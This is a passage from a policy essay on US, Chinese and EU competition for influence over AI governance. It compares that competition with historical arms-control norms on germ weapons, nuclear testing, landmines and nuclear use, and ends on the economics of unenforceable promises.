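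American companies may now have more discourse power over AI than either government. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* argues that Silicon Valley still coins the terms and decides what counts as the frontier. The contributor says Chinese labs all began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic described it as the key to self-improving AI.

### What China offers

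Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative calls for human control of AI and risk-based testing. It also declares that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive blocs. Most of the countries at the forum could agree with these positions, and the United States was the obvious target.

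China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Its thirteen points include safety and data standards, computing infrastructure, and sustainable development. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Basu sees this as a change of method, because China used to gain influence in technology mainly by exporting equipment and now also tries to change the norms that govern how people use it.

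A year later, Xi attended the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. He said that AI must always remain under human control, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. His complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" plainly referred to American export controls.

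The day before the speech, 29 states had signed the treaty that creates WAICO. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the members want to make AI available to all, narrow the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't, and deal with its risks together. They also plan to coordinate their rules and technical standards, but only for civilian AI. A council will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. None of the provisions Magliveras describes requires a member to test or limit a model.

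The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. By November 2026 there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the treaty, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that if the other signatories are slow to ratify, the organisation could begin as little more than an arrangement between two or three governments.

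Rivals may have limited reason to worry about WAICO, even though its support has grown. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institution. Two months later 29 governments signed up, but signing committed them to little. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy specialists who saw WAICO as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Graylin suspects that China intends to compete with other institutions, but he notes that most of the programme, such as training and access to computing power, closely matches what the UN already wants to do.

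China's most effective instrument may be its models. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, modify and run them on their own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the world's strongest models, just before the Shanghai conference. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that K3 costs much less to run than the leading American systems, and that people have downloaded the Qwen models of another Chinese company, Alibaba, nearly a billion times. A start-up in Nairobi that builds its product on Qwen benefits from Chinese technology even if Kenya's government ignores the action plan.

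These models also reflect the Chinese government's positions. Wong and Fedasiuk note that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss June 4, 1989 and repeat the official position on Taiwan. They add that copies still reflect their training data after researchers remove the basic filters. It is unclear how much this matters to someone who uses the model to write software.

The openness of Chinese models might not last. In July, newspapers reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to close anything. They may not have known what officials were considering, or officials may have had narrower limits in mind.

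### What the United States and the European Union offer

The Trump administration competes mainly as a supplier. A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The administration has been much less interested in common rules. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI.

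Some governments like this message. In June 2026, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. They signed it at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Ten partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined the group at the meeting, bringing it to 24. Attraction probably explains only part of this support, since several members depend on American technology and want to keep getting it.

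The European Union has few leading AI companies and competes through regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls its method the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in Europe's large market must follow European rules, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Other governments may then copy the rules, as many did with European data protection law. Companies comply under pressure, but a government that copies the law because it seems to work is responding to attraction.

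The Brussels effect may be weaker for AI. It depends on companies finding it impractical to treat Europe separately, but Wong and Fedasiuk report that Apple delayed several AI features in Europe because of its rules and that Meta held back its Llama models there. If a company can offer one product in Europe and another elsewhere, European law protects Europeans but does little for anyone else. In 2026 the EU also postponed by 16 months the special duties that its 2024 AI Act places on high-risk systems, which gives other governments a reason to wait before copying them.

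### Whether a country can change its appeal

This diplomacy is worth the money only if it changes foreigners' opinions of a country. The most striking evidence that it can comes from an experiment in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti et al., 2025), which randomly assigned 6,276 people in 19 countries on six continents to four groups. One group watched two videos from China's international broadcaster, another watched two from the American government, a third watched one of each, and a control group watched nature films. Everyone then said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American style of political system in their own country.

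SCCEI's *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?*, a Stanford summary of an early version of the study, reports that 16 percent of the control group preferred the Chinese system, compared with 54 percent of those who had watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by 8 percentage points. In the group that saw both, support for the Chinese system was 6 percentage points higher than in the control group, so the Chinese message also did better when the two competed directly.

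The change was less dramatic than "16 to 54" makes it sound. The published article says the average person moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's* reports that people answered on a six-point scale, so someone could switch sides by moving one point. The American videos also had fewer people to win over, because 84 percent of the control group already preferred the American system.

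Mazzocco (2023) adds in *Chinese State Media Abroad* that many people knew little about China to begin with. In the control group, 43 percent thought China had a democratic political system. Opinions based on so little information are easy to change, and probably easy to change back. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted. Outside an experiment, people also have to choose to watch Chinese state television, and most don't.

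The Chinese videos emphasized growth, stability and competent leaders, while the American ones praised civil liberties, diversity and enterprise. The Chinese videos worked by convincing viewers that China's government delivered results, not that it was democratic, and the effect was especially large in Africa and Latin America. If the same holds for AI, a promise of training and cheap models should appeal to people in those regions more than a statement of values would.

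Evidence from real diplomacy points the same way, though less dramatically. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) examined foreign trips by 15 leaders from nine countries over 11 years. It compared the answers of 32,456 people in 38 host countries whom pollsters happened to interview just before or just after a visit began. The visits raised approval of the visiting leader, particularly when the news media covered the leader's public events, and the effect did not disappear immediately. Militarily stronger countries generally had no advantage. This design avoids the artificial setting of the video experiment, but it tracks opinion over days rather than years.

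Neither study asked about AI, but in 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries which powers they trusted to regulate it effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China, even though the EU has the weakest AI industry of the three. The EU's strict rules may have helped earn that trust, but people who already like the EU would probably have given the same answer without them.

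*In Search of Soft Power* (2012), by Goldsmith and Horiuchi, compares public opinion surveys from 58 countries with what their governments did in 2003. Where the public thought better of American foreign policy, governments sent more troops to Iraq, even after allowing for various kinds of hard power. Opinion had a much smaller effect on votes in the UN General Assembly and on policy towards the International Criminal Court. Goldsmith and Horiuchi conclude that foreign opinion affects what governments do when the public cares about the issue.

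International AI rules are much more like UN votes than wars, in that few voters follow them. A government can therefore join WAICO or Pax Silica without considering whether its public admires China or the United States. That could change as more people come to fear AI. For now, a country's popularity probably affects foreigners' choice of AI products more than their governments' AI commitments. It also has little direct effect on the American and Chinese governments, whose restraint matters most.

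### Nye's warning about American appeal

In his last months, Nye worried that the United States was forfeiting this contest. His final essay, *The Future of American Soft Power* (2025), which Social Europe published shortly after his death, calls Donald Trump the first president to reject the idea that soft power has any value in foreign policy. Nye's evidence includes threats against Denmark, Canada and Panama, tariffs on friendly countries, withdrawal from the World Health Organization, and the dismantling of the American aid agency and Voice of America. He writes that allies who think a country is an unreliable bully are slow to cooperate and try to depend on it less. He expected China to fill the gaps.

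Basu describes a similar withdrawal in technology. The administration cut money and staff for cyber diplomacy at the State Department, and left two international groups that worked on digital rights and on helping other countries with cybersecurity.

The essay includes some of the best arguments for being less alarmed than Nye was. American soft power recovered after the wars in Vietnam and Iraq and after Trump's first term. Much of it comes from society rather than the government. For example, crowds abroad protesting the Vietnam War sang "We Shall Overcome", the anthem of the American civil rights movement. Territorial disputes with several neighbours and the ruling party's tight control of civil society make China less appealing. Nye thought restoring what Trump had destroyed would be difficult but possible.

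Later events in AI raise a further objection. The EU and Germany would probably not have joined Pax Silica, an American technology group, in June 2026 if American appeal had collapsed. A defender of Nye could answer that they joined for the chips. Tanner and colleagues report that many members wanted reassurance about their access to the most advanced American models after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Governments that like a supplier's products but doubt its reliability keep buying while they look for alternatives, much as Nye predicted. Several firms have already turned to Chinese models or begun using them alongside American ones.

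The decline's effect on AI safety is harder to judge. Washington has mostly not asked other countries to adopt common safety rules, so its lost appeal has had little chance to matter. It would matter if this administration or a later one wanted dozens of governments to follow rules it had agreed with China.

### Whether the contest rewards safety or access

Rivalry could still be good for safety, because a government that wants others to see it as a responsible AI power might try to outdo its rival in testing and disclosure. But the country that promises the most technology with the fewest conditions might win the contest for admiration instead.

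The case for optimism rests largely on China. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese officials paid little attention to the safety of advanced models while China's own models lagged behind. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, Lu argues, China's leaders want to be credible abroad and so must engage with foreign concerns. Xi's Shanghai speech gave AI risk more prominence than Chinese leaders used to give it. Another contributor, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says the speech contains Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. A leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me".

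The wish to be included in international discussions has also produced an institution. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, that could take part in those discussions. It judges that this gave more standing to people who seem genuinely worried about catastrophe, and that they may be influencing China's leaders. Ecologists gained influence over the Mediterranean clean-up in a similar way. The experts inside the association can still argue for real tests, though China may have wanted a safety body partly for appearances.

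Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, finds that Shanghai AI Lab has much of the skill needed to evaluate advanced models but little visible legal authority to examine other companies' models before release. Arcesati doubts that Xi uses "loss of control" in the same sense as safety researchers. On the commitment scale, competition for standing has so far produced words from China, along with some of the expertise that disclosure would need.

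The pessimistic case starts with what the governments being courted want. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions when it asked for views before its first global dialogue on AI in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that most kinds of participants put safety first, and that only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and infrastructure. This is a reasonable priority for a country with few data centres and no AI industry. It also means that the governments China and the United States are courting want access most, and the two countries' offers match that priority. Xi gave figures in his speech for training places and weather warnings but none for safety.

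In the same DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China interprets WAICO as a bet that developing countries will find a Shanghai-based organisation attractive because they can't afford the best American models and are tired of following other people's rules. She also expects China to tighten its domestic regulation and test more models before release. The two answers are therefore compatible to some extent, since a government can become more careful at home while competing abroad on price and openness.

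Safety and soft power conflict over the most capable models. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Schaefer observes that the risks of open release grow as models get stronger, but that Xi has reaffirmed China's commitment to it because the popularity of Chinese models gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. If Chinese testers found that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, keeping it closed would be the safe choice but would damage the reputation for openness that China has spent years building.

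The United States has a similar problem with its closed models, as the unease over Fable 5 suggests. A government that delays or restricts a powerful system for good security reasons becomes a less dependable supplier, and its rival can take its customers. Foreign buyers also can't easily tell whether a government is holding a model back because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

The contest would reward safety more if buyers could judge it. Some of the promised training could teach officials in Jakarta or Nairobi to test models themselves, and China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed in 2025 to set up an AI safety network. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. If enough countries bought only systems that had passed such an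 evaluation, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to pass it. But the tests would have to cover dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and the rivals would also compete over how to define what the tests cover.

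## Whether weapons norms have held without enforcement

Weapons norms are better evidence than competition for customers and prestige of whether a norm can restrain a government when its own security is at stake. A state that gives up a weapon may be weaker in its next war. People who believe in persuasion, or who see safety as a shared gain, expect such restraint to last at least sometimes without punishment. People who believe in pressure and payment expect states to give up only weapons they hardly wanted, and to take them back when an enemy appears. The history of germ weapons, nuclear tests, landmines and the use of nuclear weapons in war gives some evidence about who is right.

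### Germ weapons

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist spending the summer at the American arms control agency, visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons. An officer told him that germs could kill as many people as nuclear weapons for much less money. Meselson thought this was a reason not to want biological weapons. The United States could already afford nuclear weapons, so a cheap way to destroy a city would mostly help countries that couldn't.

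The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966) reports that Meselson called germ weapons militarily inconvenient, and explains that a contagious germ could spread to people outside the target. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), he also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against them. After Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he asked Henry Kissinger to look into the subject, and Kissinger happened to meet Meselson, a Harvard colleague, at an airport. Kissinger presented his findings to the National Security Council, which overwhelmingly agreed that the United States did not need these weapons. Nixon ended the programme that November. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson alone with Nixon's decision a few months later to give up military research on toxins as well.

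Meselson, a scientist, helped to persuade the US government on chemical and biological weapons, mainly by appealing to its interests. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he argues that American conduct could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether other countries took up these weapons.

It is less clear how much Nixon gave up. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that America would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so he did not need germ weapons to deter one. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a large scale, and suggests that Nixon wanted poorer countries to believe otherwise. Another likely motive was criticism of his government's use of herbicides in Vietnam. Nobody was threatening or paying him, so the decision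 does not count as coerced. But a realist can fairly say that he had a better substitute for the weapon he gave up.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It forbids states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and soon created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

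In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson found this plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team to the city and discovered that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, which contradicted the Soviet explanation.

The lack of inspections also kept the Soviets from learning that the Americans had really stopped. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the United States was cheating too, until he toured its old weapons sites in December 1991. Members of the convention then spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

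### Nuclear testing

An underground nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a stock of anthrax, because it shakes the ground. A 1963 treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the United States demanded. In August 1985, five months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests without waiting for the United States, but Ronald Reagan declined to join him.

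The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* (1985) reports that the Center for Defense Information, a lobby group in Washington, suggested a moratorium on nuclear tests to the Soviet leadership in a January 1985 letter, after the Reagan administration had turned down the group's proposal for a test ban. In April the Soviet ambassador brought an unsigned telegram in reply to the group's office, and the Soviet news agency announced that Moscow was acting at the group's urging. By crediting the group so publicly, Moscow was probably also courting its supporters.

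Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser, had more influence. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) recounts that at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), von Hippel remembers telling Velikhov in April 1986 that he had found people who were interested. Velikhov answered, "Let's invite them to Moscow!" In May, Velikhov signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Some members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, strongly opposed this openness, but by July the Americans were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres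 from the test site.

Opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge cavern. von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, explain that small explosions are easier to pick out at frequencies higher than those seismologists normally used to study earthquakes. In recordings that a Norwegian station made in 1979, an earthquake is prominent at lower frequencies, but a small Soviet test stands out clearly at higher ones. To address the cavern objection, the Americans brought seismometers that could record higher frequencies, and the teams put the permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

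Congressman Edward Markey showed the first recording to the House of Representatives on 8 August 1986. The House voted to halt American nuclear tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviets kept to their own halt. Winning enough support in the Senate took another six years.

The Soviet Union refrained from nuclear testing until the end of 1986. At its 1984 rate of 17 tests a year, it gave up about two dozen tests, roughly as many as the United States carried out over the same period. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), Gorbachev admitted that citizens were writing to him in alarm about the country's security. So the moratorium was a real limit, and nobody had coerced the Soviet Union or paid it to stop testing.

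The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing was also good publicity. In December 1986 senior officials, including the defence minister, secretly proposed resuming tests. Their memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), warns that further restraint might harm Soviet security. It also recommends keeping the number of tests in 1987 near the old level to preserve the goodwill the halt had earned abroad. American analysts had already concluded, in a report now at the Reagan Library, that Soviet leaders seemed to think the political benefits outweighed the military risks. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that its signatories had come to see testing as wrong or useless. Gorbachev may have felt differently, since Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes him as morally repelled by nuclear weapons.

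The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued in detail for the scientists' influence. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, agrees that the halt was at least partly the work of outside scientists, doctors and campaigners, and that it did not originate in the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) adds that when the Soviet system opened up after 1989, such people could promote their ideas more freely but were less successful at getting them adopted, whereas before then they had only needed to convince a few people at the top.

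Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the new Soviet ideas largely reflected economic decline. They are probably right that decline made Moscow want a cheaper foreign policy. Evangelista, in *Explaining the Cold War's end*, accepts that few observers would deny the importance of the decline. But it doesn't explain why Moscow began with a test halt that its rival had refused to join, or why it invited American scientists to a secret site.

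Argument may have had a clearer effect in February 1987. The Soviet Union was then refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States kept to the treaty limiting missile defences. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had just returned from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that defences in space would be as futile as France's Maginot Line. Gorbachev's scientific advisers had been telling him the same thing. According to von Hippel and colleagues, Sakharov's speech helped persuade the Politburo to drop its condition, even though Reagan had not abandoned his plans for missile defence. This account calls for some caution because the witnesses were friends and allies of the persuaders.

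Financial incentives did more for disarmament itself. In 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet official that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Russia eventually did this with 500 tons of uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. The prospect of that income gave Russia a strong reason to accept Neff's idea.

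In 1992 Congress ordered an end to American nuclear testing. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States had tested more than a thousand times, so it was giving up less than it would have in 1986. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. By early 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, but it is not in force because it still needs ratification by nine specific countries, including Russia, which ratified it and later withdrew. Yet North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998. Fear of punishment may explain some of this restraint, since the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan when they tested in 1998.

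The restraint may not last. Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that American tests would resume, and MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* describes the treaty's fate as uncertain. American officials also accuse Russia and China of small secret tests. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, agrees and notes that the State Department raised concerns under Joe Biden too. Von Hippel and colleagues answer that the officials have produced no evidence about Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence about China. The dispute is only about explosions small enough to be hard to detect, as nobody suspects either country of secretly carrying out large ones.

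### Landmines

The campaign against landmines closely followed the norm life cycle, with charities starting it and governments joining later. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and surgeons and survivors told officials what mines do to civilians long after a war. The Red Cross added a military argument in 1996 with a study by a retired British brigadier, which found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. His invitation bypassed the usual disarmament talks, where any country could block an agreement. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

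The realist explanation is that most signatories did not expect an invasion and hardly needed mines, whereas the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas stayed out. This is largely true, but it doesn't fit Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and whose army considered mines important for defending it. Finland nevertheless joined the ban in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. The ban also seems to have influenced some countries that stayed out. American forces, for example, have barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991.

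Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led five of its neighbours to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland announced the same intention within weeks. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. All five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, which was already receiving American mines, tried to suspend its membership, although the treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war.

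These withdrawals are good evidence for the realists. The obvious change was that Russia had become more threatening, and there was no new evidence that mines were less harmful to civilians. Still, the norm had survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and the countries that eventually left did so openly, gave their reasons and promised to protect civilians. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay because it thought the stigma against mines was worth preserving. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, which must have made the decision easier.

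### Whether there is a nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributes this partly to a belief that using them would be wrong whatever the military benefit. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain it, because the United States also did not use them against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam and Iraq. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that people treated nuclear weapons as morally different from other weapons. By the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders gave little serious thought to using them.

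But nuclear weapons might not have helped much in these wars. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer in 1991, asked for a study of how they could be used against Iraq's army. He learned that seriously damaging a single division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of them. This settled any doubts he had, for practical reasons that don't depend on a taboo against using them.

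In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate moral objections to nuclear weapons from judgments about their usefulness. They showed Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons, and the two attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 45 percent, about 51 percent did. If most people had considered nuclear weapons unthinkable, the odds of success should have made little difference.

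Sagan and Valentino made the choice much starker in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent did even if it would kill two million. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it, whichever death toll they had read. About 67 percent preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000. The 11-point gap between the two kinds of bombing suggests that people have some aversion to nuclear weapons as such, but not a large one.

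These results mostly undermine the idea that the American public would hold a president back, although survey respondents face no consequences for their answers. The results are weaker evidence about leaders, who would have to give the order and live with the precedent. Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out crises, and reported in 2018 that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

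In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian forces were driving back the Russians. Stallard (2026) writes in *The new nuclear terror* that the CIA reportedly saw a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if the rout continued. Putin did not order their use, and the CIA's director, William Burns, said that objections from Xi Jinping and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had affected the Russians. If so, social influence helped to prevent a nuclear attack. But American officials had also warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences. And the rout did not continue, because Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in fairly good order, so Putin had less need for the weapons than the CIA had feared.

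### Why states kept the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has promised to give them up by a specific date. The first years after 1945 seemed to offer a chance to prevent this. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall examines why they failed. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all of humanity that calls for extraordinary measures.

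Part of Rendall's answer, summarised in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, is that people disagreed about the danger when it mattered most. Harry Truman was only half persuaded of it, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. Truman's own words, quoted by Mian and Pelopidas (2022), support this. He called the weapon "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" and then, after Hiroshima, "the greatest thing in history". By the time more people recognised the danger, governments had built armies, alliances and strategies around the bomb. Rendall calls this an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be.

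The bomb also seems useful in most years. Many people believe it makes major wars rarer, but would make a war far worse if deterrence ever failed. Each generation enjoys the benefit and will probably escape the disaster, so it leaves most of the risk to later ones. Surveys suggest that ordinary people reason somewhat less selfishly. Many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few listed it among their country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

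Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, likewise blames a way of thinking about national security that justified deterrence and obscured the question of humanity's survival. But the terms of the early plans for international control were also a problem. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study concluding that the Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If that was why the Soviet Union rejected the plan, persuading it would have taken terms it considered fair as well as better evidence of the danger.

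Rendall thinks AI could follow the same course, though he is less sure about AI than about nuclear weapons. AI may be dangerous only until someone learns to make it safe, whereas the risk of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist. But he argues that making AI safe may be a long, untidy process, and that a solution may not last. The risk might then look small each year but become large over time. He borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who liken AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them richer except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

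### How AI compares

Restraint was easier when the weapon was less useful. Nixon renounced biological weapons when he had more useful nuclear ones, and most of the landmine treaty's members had no enemy at the border. Frontier AI is much harder to give up. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology, notes that critics of the comparison stress how widely AI is used across the economy. A government that stopped developing it would lose its uses in industry and scientific research as well as in weapons, and would have no substitute. Private companies with customers, investors and lobbyists also build most frontier AI, which makes it harder to stop than work at a government weapons centre that Nixon could close by order.

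The comparison is more encouraging for AI systems that nobody can control, because they have something in common with a contagious germ, which may infect the side that releases it. Scientists could tell a president or party leader that such a system would be a bad weapon even for its owner, as Meselson told American officials about germ weapons. This argument would fail with a leader who expects to control the AI.

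The risk of detection seems to have prevented secret cheating but not open withdrawal. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a massive scale, and nobody could check its compliance. Since 1998, no country except North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test, which foreign seismologists would probably notice. Finland left the landmine treaty openly, so inspectors would have made no difference.

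AI development is easier to detect than anthrax production but harder to detect than a nuclear test. A large training run produces no seismic signal, but it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Smaller runs, stolen copies and software improvements are much easier to hide. Seismic stations could also record an explosion from outside the test site without revealing how the bomb worked. The equivalent for AI would be a device that measured how much computing a data centre was doing without exposing the model.

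Scientists had the most influence when a leader was willing to listen. Meselson and Velikhov each had access to their country's leadership and made an argument that many of their colleagues shared. Some AI scientists have similar access, but there is much less agreement among their colleagues. This influence can also disappear quickly, as Evangelista found it did when Soviet politics changed. The Soviet Union first halted nuclear testing in 1958, and a comprehensive test ban treaty took another 38 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

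A narrow AI commitment is therefore more likely to hold than a broad one. A government would give up little by keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because it would have its own reasons to fear a malfunction, although a rival would find it hard to check compliance. A cap on the largest training runs would be easier to monitor, but it would require governments to give up something they badly want. If the United States and China agreed to such a cap during a calm period, the landmine treaty suggests that either might leave when it next felt threatened.

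Either government could still follow the Soviet Union's example in Kazakhstan and, without a treaty, invite the other country's scientists to install measuring equipment at one of its data centres. Velikhov's invitation did not stop American tests in 1986, but it gave American supporters of a ban evidence to show Congress. It also came from a government that had already stopped testing. An AI power that opened a data centre while training ever larger models could show visitors less evidence of restraint.

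## What experiments show about promises and framing

Experimenters choose at random who hears a promise or an argument, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the words. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun the 1980s without Velikhov to see whether Gorbachev would have stopped nuclear tests anyway. Most participants in experiments are students or ordinary citizens, and their choices are far simpler than a government's. But experiments can test whether people ignore promises nobody can enforce, as advocates of pressure and payment tend to assume.

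### The theory of cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. An example is a minister announcing that her country will not race to build AI, without offering inspections or risking a penalty.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint should achieve nothing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so it would race even if it fully believed its rival's promise. The promise also gives the listener no information. A state gains from its rival's restraint whether or not it means to hold back itself, so honest and dishonest governments would make the same announcement.

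A promise can matter in an assurance game, where each state wants to hold back if the other does. In the earlier payoff example, a state facing a 25 percent risk of catastrophe had to be about 46 percent sure of its rival's restraint before it would hold back. A conversation that raised its confidence from 40 to 50 percent would change its decision, even though nobody could enforce the promises made.

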